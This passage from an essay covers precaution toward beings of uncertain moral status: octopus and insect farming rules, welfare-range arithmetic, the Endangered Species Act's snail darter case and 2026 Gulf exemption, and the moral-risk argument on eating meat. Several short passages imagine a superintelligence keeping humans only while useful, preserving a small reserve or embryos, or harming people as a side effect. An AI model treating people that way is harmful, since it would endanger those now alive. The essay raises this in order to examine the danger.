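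Some countries have gone further than Britain and banned boiling crustaceans alive. FoodNavigator lists Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand, and Species Unite's *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive* adds Austria and parts of Italy. Switzerland's ban took effect in 2018, three years before the British review. Neither the European Union nor the United States has general rules on how people kill crustaceans, though two members of New York City's council have introduced a bill to stop restaurants boiling them alive. Norway and New Zealand prohibit boiling even though they have many lobster fishermen who might object, while Switzerland and Austria are landlocked and have none.

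## Octopus farms and insect farms

Any precaution British ministers took for crabs and lobsters had to accommodate people who already made a living from them. Octopus farming and industrial insect farming are new, so governments could have decided whether to allow them before many jobs depended on them. Birch counts both octopuses and insects as sentience candidates, and the evidence for sentience in the two is more similar than most people would guess. Two American states have banned octopus farms, though neither had any. Insect farmers raise more than a trillion insects a year, with almost no welfare laws covering them.

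### The octopus evidence in 2026

In 2021, Birch and colleagues had high or very high confidence that octopuses meet seven of their eight criteria for sentience. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), a reassessment by Schnell and colleagues, lowers the number to six, which moves octopuses from "very strong" evidence of sentience to "strong" on the 2021 scale. It raises cuttlefish from four to six and squid from four to five, and leaves the little-studied nautiluses at one. As in 2021, every unmet criterion reflects a lack of evidence rather than confidence that the animals fail it.

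*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes the main experiment on pain relief, which is one weak point. Researchers injected acid into one arm of an octopus. The animal groomed the spot and learned to avoid the chamber linked with the injection. Injured octopuses that received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, came to prefer the chamber linked with the drug, while octopuses injected with harmless salt water did not. The injured octopuses seemed to value the painkiller, which is the criterion that Birch and colleagues found compelling on its own.

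But Schnell and colleagues noticed that the experiment had no control group of injured octopuses that went through the same routine with salt water in place of lidocaine. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the animals liked the second chamber for another reason, perhaps because their pain was already fading by the time they were in it. This may be why octopuses were judged to meet one fewer criterion than before. The lower score, published in January 2026, had no visible effect on the politics of octopus farming, which was moving in the octopuses' favour.

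### Nueva Pescanova's plan

Octopuses are hard to breed in captivity. Nueva Pescanova, a large Spanish seafood company, spent eight years trying and announced in 2019 that it had completed the whole reproductive cycle. Two years later it applied for a site in the port of Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria. BOE's *Anuncio de la Autoridad Portuaria de Las Palmas* (2021), the notice in Spain's official gazette, gives the area as about 5.3 hectares. According to Pilar (2026), in *Nueva Pescanova abandona el polémico proyecto para crear la primera granja*, the company planned to produce 3,000 tonnes a year, or up to a million octopuses of about three kilograms each.

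Nueva Pescanova's farm would have been the first commercial octopus farm in the world. WeAreAquaculture's *Nueva Pescanova withdraws plans for the world's first octopus farm* reports a planned investment of €65 million and 300 jobs, half of them indirect. SeafoodSource's *Nueva Pescanova withdraws plans for world's first commercial octopus farm* reports a planned investment of €50 million.

Octopuses are solitary and often eat each other, so campaigners objected to crowding them into tanks. They also objected to the proposal to slaughter them in a slurry of ice and water. *NGOs call for an EU ban on octopus farming* (2026), an open letter to two European commissioners, points out that the EU's own food safety agency considers that method inhumane. The only figures from a working farm come from a Mexican operation. According to *Colombia Wants to Ban an Industry Before It Starts* (HERBIVORE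 CLUB, 2026), a Colombian bill reports that mortality there reached 52% and attributes 30% to cannibalism.

None of this would have broken EU welfare law. The EU's rules on farming and slaughter leave out invertebrates, so no welfare rule would have governed how Nueva Pescanova kept or killed a million octopuses. But the EU's rules on animal experiments have covered octopuses since 2013, so a Spanish scientist needs official approval to injure even one.

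### Why the company withdrew

Environmental law did create obstacles for the farm. In 2023 the Canary Islands' environmental commission decided that the company's simplified paperwork was insufficient and required a full study of the farm's impact. Arce (2026) reports in *Adiós a la granja de pulpos de Nueva Pescanova tras cinco años* that the company never submitted the study, and that the port authority began proceedings in May 2026 to let the application lapse. SeafoodSource, citing the Spanish newspaper El Diario, adds that the farm's wastewater permit procedure had also expired because the company missed a deadline.

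In July 2026 Nueva Pescanova wrote to the port authority to withdraw its application for the Las Palmas octopus farm. The Fish Site's *Nueva Pescanova withdraws Las Palmas octopus farm plan* quotes its reasons as the "significant extension of administrative deadlines" and uncertainty over the "completion of environmental and sectoral procedures". The fullest report of the letter, Libertad Digital's *Nueva Pescanova retira su solicitud para instalar una granja de pulpos* (2026), says the company attributed the decision solely to business and regulatory considerations. The company did not concede that the farm was technically or environmentally unviable, and it left open the possibility of trying again elsewhere. The port authority formally accepted the withdrawal on 8 October.

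Campaigners give a different account of the withdrawal. Tessa Gonzalez of the Aquatic Life Institute, which led much of the opposition, called it "a watershed moment" and said "the most responsible innovation is restraint". Compassion in World Farming's *Stop octopus farming and the expansion of carnivorous aquaculture* claims "a major victory" after five years of campaigning. The port authority had received more than 42,000 emails, and several groups were planning a protest for 25 July, two days after Libertad Digital reported the letter.

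Both accounts could be true. In 2022 more than 130 groups and several prominent scientists wrote to the islands' environmental agency about the farm, and FoodIngredientsFirst's *Nueva Pescanova abandons world-first octopus farm after regulatory delays* reports that campaigners' concerns contributed to the demand for a full study. Comisionado de Transparencia de Canarias' *Resolución estimatoria formal y terminación sobre solicitud de información* (2026), a ruling by the islands' transparency commissioner, records that the animal charity AnimaNaturalis also asked for the waste-water file in May 2026, complained when officials didn't answer, and got access in June. People who cared about octopuses probably helped to stop the farm, but they had to rely on rules about sea water.

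Nueva Pescanova might have given up anyway. Octopuses eat meat, which makes them expensive to feed, and FoodIngredientsFirst mentions reports that investment had already stalled by late 2024. The company said it withdrew only for business and regulatory reasons, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve it, so the withdrawal doesn't count as restraint.

### Bans on farms that did not exist

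Legislators in the United States did act for the octopuses' sake. Washington State banned octopus farming in 2024. California followed later that year and also banned the sale of farmed octopus. In the US Senate, Sheldon Whitehouse and Lisa Murkowski introduced the OCTOPUS Act, which would ban farming and imports, with fines of up to $100,000 per violation. The bill died in committee, and they reintroduced it in June 2025. Species Unite's *Protect Octopuses from Commercial Farming in the U.S* quotes Whitehouse calling octopuses "among the most intelligent creatures in the oceans" and Murkowski on stopping the practice "before it takes root".

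Spain is also debating a bill that would ban intensive octopus farming and restrict the sale of octopus farmed abroad, according to Spanish News Today's *Spain wants to ban octopus farming due to their superior intelligence* (2026). The Colombian bill also covers squid and cuttlefish, and would ban imports. Legislators in Chile and Mexico have made similar proposals.

The import clauses deserve some credit, because without them people could still eat octopus farmed elsewhere, just as Californians could have done with pork if Proposition 12 had applied only to farms in California. But these bans required very little sacrifice. No American company had to close anything, and nobody had to stop eating octopus, because all the octopus on sale was caught in the wild.

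Other companies may still try to farm octopuses. Grupo Profand, another Spanish seafood company, is developing a research hatchery in Galicia. In May 2026, a coalition of 182 groups asked Japan's government to reconsider its public funding for farming octopuses and their relatives. In *Spain’s octopus industry faces collapse amid overfishing, climate shifts and global demand*, Javier Ojeda of Spain's aquaculture association told Hammerschlag that octopus farming "cannot be stopped". He acknowledged welfare concerns but thought the answer was to find best practices. His argument was partly that people have long eaten octopuses.

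### The octopuses people still catch

Fishing fleets land roughly 350,000 tonnes of octopus a year worldwide, well over a hundred times the farm's planned output. At three kilograms each, that is more than a hundred million animals. None of the bans or bills limits this catch.

In the summer of 2025, Spain closed its octopus fishery for three months to let the stock recover. One fisherman told Hammerschlag that once the season opened, "we'll destroy it all in two weeks". A century-old processing factory in O Carballino, a Galician town that calls itself the octopus capital of Spain, has bought nothing from local waters in ten years and gets its octopuses from Morocco and Mauritania.

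One can defend banning octopus farms while allowing octopus fishing. A wild octopus lives as octopuses do until someone catches it, whereas a farmed one would spend its whole life in a tank with animals it would normally avoid or eat. Farms might not have spared wild octopuses, since cheaper octopus could have led people to eat more of it.

The defence covers how the animals live but not how they die. The killing methods listed in the Colombian bill include cutting, striking, suffocation and immersion in ice, and according to the bill nobody has a scientifically validated way of stunning an octopus. If ice slurry is a reason to forbid a farm, it is also a reason to look for a better way of killing the octopuses that fishers already sell. Governments have shown much less interest in doing that than in banning farms. The letter to the European commissioners also recommends banning imports of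 farmed octopus to protect EU fishers and processors from unfair competition, so the ban would benefit people who already kill octopuses.

### Flies, cockroaches and the New York Declaration

Biologists now place insects inside the crustacean family tree. In 2022 a team that included two scientists from the decapod review applied its eight criteria to six orders of insects. Barrett (2024) summarises the results in *New frontiers in animal welfare science*. Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six criteria with high or very high confidence, and adult bees, ants and wasps met four.

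True crabs, which British law recognises as sentient, met five, fewer than flies did. Flies also equalled the latest score for octopuses. Barrett, an entomologist, concludes that insect sentience is at least as plausible as decapod sentience, and that at least some adult insects warrant similar legal protection.

There are good reasons not to rely on the number six. Barrett warns that flies and cockroaches may outscore bees only because researchers have run more of the relevant experiments on the fruit fly and the American cockroach, which are standard laboratory animals. Farmers raise other species, mainly black soldier flies, yellow mealworms and crickets. They also kill most of the flies and mealworms as larvae, before their brains are anything like an adult's. The scores above are for adults, so a sceptic could accept everything in the review and still doubt that fly larvae feel pain.

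The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched at New York University in April 2024, makes no distinction by age. Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and the philosopher Kristin Andrews organised the declaration, which is only a few sentences long. It states that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and a "realistic possibility" of it in fish and many invertebrates, including at least cephalopods, decapods and insects. It also states that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility when making decisions that affect the animal.

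The Declaration is about conscious experience of any kind, which is slightly broader than sentience, since a creature might in principle see colours without anything feeling good or bad to it. It doesn't specify how probable a "realistic possibility" is or recommend anything beyond considering the risks. But hundreds of scientists and philosophers have signed it, and it puts octopuses and insects in the same category, so a government couldn't cite it to justify treating them differently.

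### A trillion insects

The modern insect farming industry dates from 2013, when the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a report recommending insects as a source of protein for a growing population. In *Shutting the Gate on Insect-Based Agriculture*, the law professor Reddy describes the rush of investment that followed. Most of the industry's output feeds other farmed animals. Companies that sell insects as human food have presented them as an alternative to "meat", which Reddy finds odd, since insects are animals.

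Farms raise between 1 and 1.2 trillion insects a year for food and feed, according to a 2020 estimate. About a quarter die of disease, cannibalism, starvation or drowning before processing or sale. Between 79 and 94 billion are alive on an average day, which implies that the average farmed insect lives about four weeks.

Farmers usually kill crickets and mealworms by freezing them. Some put insects into a freeze-dryer alive, and others use heat. Farmers often shred black soldier fly larvae, which may be the most humane of these methods because a grinder with the right settings can destroy a larva almost instantly. Barrett and colleagues have published recommendations on how to achieve this.

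Barrett lists other problems that a farmer could fix. Adult black soldier flies kept for breeding can starve or dry out because nobody gives them food or water. Larvae packed too densely in their feed can overheat and die. Many species avoid light, but farms keep the lights on. Fly larvae do gather in dense masses naturally, so they probably suffer less from crowding than an octopus would.

Almost no welfare law covers farmed insects. The EU's farming and slaughter rules exclude invertebrates, including insects, although its feed regulations count insects as "farmed animals" and restrict what they may eat. British ministers haven't added insects to the Sentience Act. The American Animal Welfare Act covers only warm-blooded animals. Norway's welfare law covers honeybees but no other insects. The European industry association has issued voluntary guidance, adapted from principles that came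 out of the Brambell committee's report on hens, pigs and cattle.

In 2021 the Dutch bank Rabobank forecast that demand for insect protein could reach half a million tonnes by 2030. A later projection based on that forecast estimated more than 8 trillion farmed insects a year. The two figures are roughly consistent, since a million tonnes would take about 15 trillion larvae. Going from one trillion insects to eight trillion in a decade requires growth of about 23% a year.

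The industry's finances make that look unlikely. Ÿnsect, a French mealworm company that had raised more than $600 million, lost about €80 million in 2023, and a court put it into liquidation in December 2025. Aspire, which had built an enormous cricket factory in Ontario, cut about two-thirds of its staff in late 2024. Insect meal still costs much more than the fishmeal it is meant to replace. Other large producers survived, and a cheaper process could make the forecasts plausible again, but for now one trillion insects is a safer assumption than eight trillion.

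### Insects counted in chickens

Suppose that a farmed insect has a 10% chance of being sentient, and that if it is, its welfare matters 1% as much as a chicken's. Then a trillion insects matter, in expectation, as much as a billion chickens:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1,000,000,000

That is close to the number of meat chickens that British farmers slaughter in a year. Even someone who thinks insects probably feel nothing, and count for very little if they do, would have to treat insect farming as a problem the size of the British chicken industry.

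The 10% is a guess. The best-known source for weights like the 1% is Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that published estimates of animals' "welfare ranges" in 2023. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at any one time, on a scale where a human's is 1. Nobody can measure this directly, so the researchers listed about ninety traits that might be related to it, such as play, anxiety-like behaviour and learning from harm. They searched the scientific literature for each trait in eleven kinds of animal, ran the results through several models, and adjusted for the probability that each animal is sentient.

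Their middle estimates were 0.332 for chickens, 0.213 for octopuses and 0.013 for black soldier flies. The estimate for a fly is about 4% of that for a chicken, and it already accounts for doubt about whether flies are sentient. On those figures, a trillion flies matter as much as 39 billion chickens.

Critics can object that a list of traits shows how many things an animal can do, which may have little to do with how intensely it feels. The method also assumes that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain. The estimates are extremely uncertain, with the fly's ranging from zero to 0.196. Some people would prefer to count neurons. A fruit fly has about 140,000 in its brain and a chicken about 200 million, which would put the fly at 0.07% of a chicken. With the same 10% chance of sentience, a trillion insects would then equal 70 million chickens. Rethink Priorities replies that there is no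 good evidence that more neurons make feelings stronger.

So choices that look reasonable give answers from 70 million chickens to 39 billion, and an insect farmer who wanted a lower figure could easily find an argument for one. The octopus farm is much smaller by any of these measures. A million octopuses, weighted by Rethink Priorities' middle estimates, equal about 640,000 chickens, roughly a hundredth of the lowest figure for insects. An octopus would spend a year or more on the farm, while an insect spends about four weeks. Accounting for that narrows the gap to less than tenfold, but the insect figure is still larger.

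Insect farming can also be defended on moral grounds, because it could spare fish. Fishing fleets catch an estimated 500 billion to 1.1 trillion fish a year for fishmeal. Replacing a quarter of that fishmeal would take 40 to 80 trillion fly larvae and, if fleets caught fewer fish as a result, would spare perhaps 125 to 275 billion fish, or about one for every 300 larvae. If larvae and fish are treated equally badly, the exchange makes things worse when a larva matters more than about 1/300 as much as an anchovy, after allowing for doubt about their moral status. People could sincerely disagree about whether it does.

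### Charisma, livelihoods and evidence

Differences in the evidence of sentience don't fully explain why people oppose octopus farms but give farmed flies almost no legal protection. Scientists have studied octopuses themselves, whereas the case for sentience in black soldier fly larvae rests on studies of adult fruit flies. That could justify weaker rules for insects, but it can't easily justify having almost none, particularly when killing the larvae quickly would cost farmers so little.

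Charisma explains more. In 2020 *My Octopus Teacher*, a film about a diver's friendship with an octopus, reached millions of viewers on Netflix, and it later won an Oscar. SeafoodSource reported that organisations researching octopus farming blamed the film for some of the growing opposition. The senators and the Spanish bill's supporters talk about how clever octopuses are, but as Bentham pointed out, cleverness is different from the ability to suffer. Ángel González, a Spanish marine scientist working on Profand's hatchery, complains that people have started attributing personality to an invertebrate. He has a point about the public's reasoning, although the case for protecting octopuses doesn't depend on their having personalities.

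Yet an octopus in a Moroccan trap is as charismatic as one in a tank on Gran Canaria, and it has the same nervous system. The difference is that boats, factories and restaurants already depend on trapped octopuses. Farmed octopuses would also lead poor lives, which is a further reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't explain why governments have done so little about how fishing crews kill octopuses. The reason is probably that people already make their living from the catch. Murkowski is candid about this when speaking of acting before the practice "takes root", and HERBIVORE CLUB makes the same argument for the Colombian bill.

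Past investment wasn't decisive by itself. Nueva Pescanova's eight years of research didn't save its farm, and insect farming had hardly any investors to protect in 2013, when governments could have set welfare rules at almost no cost. A UN agency was telling governments that insects would help to feed the world, and very few voters cared how the insects were treated. People seem to need to like an animal before they ask whether to give it the benefit of the doubt, and even then they are much more willing to do so if nobody yet makes a living from the animal.

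This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a comparison of only two industries. The failure of Ÿnsect and the troubles of its competitors partly test it, because fewer investors and jobs now stand in the way of rules for insect farms. A year after Ÿnsect went into liquidation, there is no sign of a government using the opportunity to introduce such rules.

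## Endangered species and the limits of the law that protects them

American law doesn't protect farmed crickets, but the Endangered Species Act of 1973 once stopped a nearly finished dam to save a three-inch fish. The Act has little to do with sentience. Nobody had to show that the fish could feel pain, and more than half of the American species the Act covers are plants. Its supporters were unsure what a species might turn out to be worth, and they knew that nobody could bring one back. Miller and colleagues similarly argue, addressing future AIs, that a superintelligence should keep humans around because it can't yet tell what it would lose.

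### Caution under unknown value

Two federal agencies run the Act. The Fish and Wildlife Service covers most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service covers most marine ones. They list a species as endangered if it is at risk of extinction and as threatened if it is likely to become so. They must base this decision on scientific evidence alone, without considering what the listing might cost.

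The Act then restricts people in two main ways. Section 7 requires every federal agency to make sure nothing it does, funds or permits is likely to jeopardise a listed species or ruin its critical habitat. The agency consults one of the two services, which may write a "biological opinion" on the likely harm. Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal, which includes killing, wounding, harassing and harming it. The services can allow some "incidental" take, meaning harm that is a by-product of a lawful activity, if those responsible follow set conditions. Any citizen can sue to enforce the Act.

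Only four members of the House of Representatives voted against the final bill. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) quotes at length from the House committee report that argued for the bill. The committee called the value of the world's genetic heritage "quite literally, incalculable". It wrote that "sheer self-interest impels us to be cautious", because species "may provide answers to questions which we have not yet learned to ask". Its example was a chemical important in regulating human ovulation, which scientists had found in a common plant. If the plant had died out first, nobody would have thought of making the chemical.

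The last remark matters for the comparison with AI, because caution out of self-interest isn't restraint for the weaker party's sake, and it can end once the interest is met. The committee noted that once chemists had analysed the plant, they could make the chemical themselves, so this particular reason for keeping the plant was gone. A superintelligence that kept humans for what it might learn from them could also lose that reason once it had learned enough. The Act itself mentions beauty, history and recreation as well as science, but as things of value to the American people.

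The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, complains in *a critique of TVA v. Hill* that the word "incalculable" comes from the legislative history and has no support in the Act's text. That is a reasonable complaint about how judges should read statutes. The committee's report is still good evidence of the argument made to Congress, though many members who accepted it were probably thinking of eagles and whales.

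### The snail darter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on the Tellico Dam in 1967. In August 1973 the zoologist David Etnier was snorkelling in the Little Tennessee, the river the dam would flood, when he found a small, snail-eating fish that no scientist had described. President Nixon signed the Endangered Species Act that December, and in 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the fish, known as the snail darter, as endangered. The reservoir would deprive it of the clean gravel and moving water it needed.

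Hank Hill, a law student at the University of Tennessee, sued with the help of his professor, Zygmunt Plater. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably destroy the fish's habitat but refused to stop a project that had already cost about $78 million. An appeals court stopped it, and in June 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by six votes to three, finding that Congress had "spoken in the plainest words" in giving endangered species the highest priority. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress meant to reverse the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost", and that judges had no authority to make "fine utilitarian calculations" weighing the value of the species against that of the dam.

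On this reading, the Act ruled out deciding by the kind of arithmetic described in the first section. If the harm is beyond calculation, no gain can outweigh it. Critics found this absurd, since Tennessee alone had 85 to 90 species of darter and scientists were discovering about one more a year. Justice Lewis Powell predicted in his dissent that Congress would change the law.

Congress did so within five months. The 1978 amendments created the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials who can exempt a project even if it will wipe out a species. People call it the "God Squad" because of this power. Ordinarily, the committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that it matters regionally or nationally, and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species.

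In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, mostly for economic reasons. Charles Schultze, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said that the dam was 95% complete and that its total benefits still wouldn't cover the cost of finishing it. Sparing the snail darter would have saved money, so the committee didn't have to put a high value on the fish to rule in its favor.

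The dam's supporters in Congress then bypassed the committee. In June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added to a spending bill a paragraph ordering TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Act, and the House accepted it in under a minute without hearing it read. The Senate eventually agreed, and President Carter signed the bill, with regret, in September. TVA closed the gates in November 1979, and the reservoir destroyed the darter's habitat in the Little Tennessee.

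The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and from 1980 they found more, previously unknown populations. The Fish and Wildlife Service took it off the list in 2022 as recovered. Then in 2025 a team led by Thomas Near, a biologist at Yale, concluded from its genes and anatomy that it had never been a separate species, only an eastern population of the stargazing darter. It might have qualified for protection anyway, because the Act can cover a distinct population of a vertebrate species. Everyone involved in the lawsuit had been unsure what the species was worth, but none of them had known that its status as a species was also in doubt.

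### Fifteen minutes in March 2026

The committee granted a conditional exemption to a Wyoming dam on the same day it refused one to Tellico Dam. It rarely met after that. In 1992 it exempted 13 of 44 timber sales in the habitat of the northern spotted owl, and it next met on 31 March 2026 to consider oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico.

The animal most at risk was Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Marine Technology News' *Endangered Gulf of Mexico Whale Threatened by Oil and Gas Vessel Strikes* gives the official estimate of its numbers as 51. In May 2025, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *New NMFS opinion on oil, gas operations includes jeopardy finding* (2025), the National Marine Fisheries Service found that oil and gas operations as proposed were "likely to jeopardize the continued existence of the Rice's whale" because ships would hit the animals. Earthjustice's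 *Protecting Critically Endangered Rice's Whale From Oil and Gas Impacts*, a page by lawyers challenging the opinion, says that the service expected ships to kill nine whales and seriously injure three more over the coming decades. Nine whales are more than a sixth of the estimated population. The service also set out an alternative that it thought would reduce the danger to an acceptable level, in which ships would keep to speed limits and stay at least 500 metres from any Rice's whale their crews spotted.

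Environmental groups sued the day the opinion came out, arguing that it was too weak. Louisiana also sued, arguing that there was no evidence that a ship from the oil and gas programme had ever hit a Rice's whale. In January 2026 a federal judge there ruled that parts of the opinion protected the whale too much.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited these lawsuits as his reason for seeking an exemption. In a memorandum from what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), he wrote that a court might strike down the opinion, which would remove the legal protection for Gulf operations. Those operations produce about two million barrels of oil a day, 15% of the country's crude. He argued that losing this oil would raise American petrol prices by 16–21% in 2027, enrich Russia and Iran, and disrupt fuel supplies to military bases. The United States was then at war with Iran, and shipping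 through the Strait of Hormuz was already difficult.

The Act says that the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security, so the committee treated its ordinary tests as irrelevant. *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the officials met and approved the exemption in 15 minutes. The vote was unanimous, and nobody had used the national security clause before.

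Hegseth conceded that Gulf production was not about to stop, but wrote that the government should remove the threat "rather than waiting to see if it materializes". Like the House committee in 1973, he held that a large, uncertain loss justifies acting early, but he was worried about losing oil. An agent that is cautious about everything it might lose won't necessarily be cautious about harming the weaker party.

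In 2024 a judge in Maryland struck down the previous biological opinion, and Hegseth pointed out that drilling would have had to stop if the judge hadn't delayed the order. But the delay gave the Fisheries Service enough time to write a new opinion. Andrew Mergen and Erika Kranz, both Harvard lawyers, say in the Yale Journal on Regulation that no such ruling seemed imminent in 2026 and that no oil company is reported to have asked for the exemption. Earthjustice's *'Extinction Committee' Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* adds that the Act had not led officials to refuse a single permit or reject a development plan. Officials therefore gave up a legal safeguard while it still placed little burden on them.

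### Protections that remain, and the lawsuits

Hegseth wrote that the exemption "will not materially increase the risk to protected species" because the measures that regulators had already identified would continue. The committee's order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), requires the "avoidance or minimization measures" in the existing opinions to continue. But it also frees federal agencies from their section 7 duties for these activities and lifts the ban on take for as long as the activities last.

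How much protection this leaves is unclear. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* says it is uncertain whether or how anyone can enforce the remaining measures under the Act. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's briefing, *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, tells operators they may be able to ask officials to reconsider the wildlife conditions in their permits. The order doesn't name the alternative that the Fisheries Service added to save the whale, although its wording is probably broad enough to include it.

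The speed limits and the distance rule are still in force, and if crews follow them, the vote may change little for the whales. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law School, told PBS that President Trump could become the first person in history to knowingly wipe out a species, which overstates the risk while those rules remain. But the agencies no longer have to consult the Fisheries Service again if the whales decline, and with 51 left, a few extra deaths could matter a great deal.

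The exemption has already ended one attempt to get the whale more protection. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion as moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). Plaintiffs challenging the exemption itself argue that the committee skipped required steps and that the security finding had no rational basis. Federal trial judges dismissed three of these cases on 16, 20 and 23 November. In the last ruling, the judge held that only appeals courts can hear such challenges and did not decide whether the exemption was lawful (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026). Related cases are still pending in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

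### Extinctions prevented

The Act's defenders can point to a good record. Only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed since 1973 have gone extinct, which is under 2%, according to *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), an article for the campaign group NRDC. But that figure doesn't show how many species would have died out without the Act. Some listed species were never in immediate danger, and some of the 32 were probably extinct before they were listed.

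In 2019 Noah Greenwald and three colleagues at the Center for Biological Diversity, which often sues to enforce the Endangered Species Act, estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. They took the number of listed species and applied an assumed extinction rate for species in that much danger. The estimate depends heavily on that rate, so 291 is a rough guide.

Individual cases are more convincing. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. The Fish and Wildlife Service and its partners caught every wild one, bred them in zoos and began releasing their young in 1992. There are now more than 500. Black-footed ferrets came back from 18 animals in the same way. Both species would very probably have died out if people had left them alone.

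Some of this protection was expensive. After campaigners sued under this Act and others to protect the northern spotted owl, logging in the federal forests of the Pacific Northwest fell by more than 80% between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, and mill towns lost thousands of jobs. This is better evidence for the hopeful argument than any ban on octopus farms, because an established industry was making money from those forests. But campaigners and judges forced the change on the loggers, using a law that Congress had passed before anyone knew what it would cost.

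That law has since weakened in practice. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports that three species gained protection in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973.

### Preserving a species and sparing individuals

The Act protects individual animals, but only because their kind is rare. Shooting a single condor is a crime, and the 2015 listing of captive chimpanzees protected each one. In 2011 Congress removed grey wolves in Montana and Idaho from the list, though they could suffer just as much as before, and hunters there have killed thousands since.

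Saving one species can even require killing members of another. Barred owls, which spread west across North America during the twentieth century, are driving out the northern spotted owl. In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. People concerned with species can accept the plan easily, because the barred owl will survive as a species. But barred owls are as likely to be sentient as spotted owls, and there are far more of them, so someone concerned only with individual birds would need a very good reason to accept it.

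A superintelligence that valued humanity as a species could reason in the same way, assuming it wanted to conserve anything at all. The condor survived as a species after its population fell to 22 birds. A reserve of 10,000 people would save humanity from extinction even if more than 99.999% of those now alive had died, and an AI interested mainly in human genes might preserve only frozen embryos. People who hope that an AI's doubt about their moral status will save them usually want it to save the people who already exist, which would require the AI to think that each of them might matter.

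The Act also doesn't protect an insect pest if protecting it would present an "overwhelming and overriding risk to man". Few people would object to this exception, but it lets the stronger party decide who counts as a pest.

### Harm as a side effect

TVA had nothing against the snail darter. It started building the dam six years before anyone knew the fish existed. Stephen Hawking used a similar example in 2015 to explain the danger of AI. He wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project can flood an anthill that is in the way without hating ants.

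Most of the animals people kill at sea are fish they catch on purpose, but much of the harm to wild animals on land is a by-product of other activities. Collisions with buildings, mostly with windows, kill an estimated 365 to 988 million birds a year in the United States, many times more than hunters shoot. In Australia, Hugh Finn and Nahiid Stephens estimated in 2017 that land clearing in Queensland and New South Wales kills more than 50 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year. Machines crush some of them, and others starve or are killed by predators after losing their cover. Both figures are rough because nobody counts the dead animals.

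Doubt about animals' moral status can't restrain someone who never thinks about them. A farmer who clears a field doesn't consider whether lizards are sentient, let alone judge it too unlikely to matter. People who don't think about the animals also overlook cheap precautions, such as marking glass so that birds can see it.

Section 7 is unusual in requiring agencies to look for the harm they might cause before they act, even if they don't intend it. It applies only to listed species, and only where a federal agency is involved. But without it, the Fisheries Service might never have estimated how many whales the oil industry's ships would hit. The 2026 exemption removes that requirement for oil and gas in the Gulf.

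The administration has also narrowed the meaning of "harm" under section 9 so that it no longer covers destroying a listed animal's habitat, as it had for decades. In Bittel's example, spearing the last few fish of an endangered species would still be illegal, but bulldozing the pond they live in would not. Law360's *ESA 'Harm' Rollback Defies 50-Year Precedent, Groups Say* reports that the Sierra Club and other groups have sued to restore the old meaning. If the groups lose, the ban on take will mostly stop people who mean to hurt an endangered animal, but most endangered animals in the United States are in danger because people wanted the land or water they live in.

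## What people do when they doubt that eating meat is right

Anyone who orders a steak is paying someone to kill a cow, whereas builders who flood a valley may never think about the fish in it. Diners are also a simpler case than governments or industries, since they have no voters or investors to satisfy and can usually order something else. Hardly any of them doubt that cows feel pain, so any doubts they have about eating meat are mostly moral. Psychologists can ask about these doubts, try to change them, and see what the diners eat afterwards.

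### The moral-risk argument

Some philosophers think being unsure whether animals matter is a good reason not to eat them. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, imagines a man called Douglas who has thought hard about whether pigs have significant moral status and still doesn't know. Douglas would enjoy other food, but he wants pork, so he kills a pig and eats it. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out not to matter, much as someone who demolishes a building without checking inside is to blame even if it was empty.

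Guerrero's principle applies to people who know that they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status. They are blameworthy if they kill it or have it killed, unless they believe that something "of substantial moral significance" compels them to. The principle covers shoppers as well as butchers, and Guerrero doesn't think the pleasure of eating pork is significant enough to excuse them.

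Guerrero works through an expected-value calculation like the one in the first section. If Douglas thinks there is a 50% chance that pigs matter, and killing one that matters does 100 units of harm, he needs a gain of more than 50 units to justify killing one. But Guerrero prefers a principle that doesn't rely on such figures, because people rarely have them. Probability still matters, since the principle covers only people who are really unsure. He suggests that this could mean anyone who puts the chance between 35% and 65%, and he also considers looser versions. Someone who became 95% sure that pigs don't matter would probably not be covered by any of these versions.

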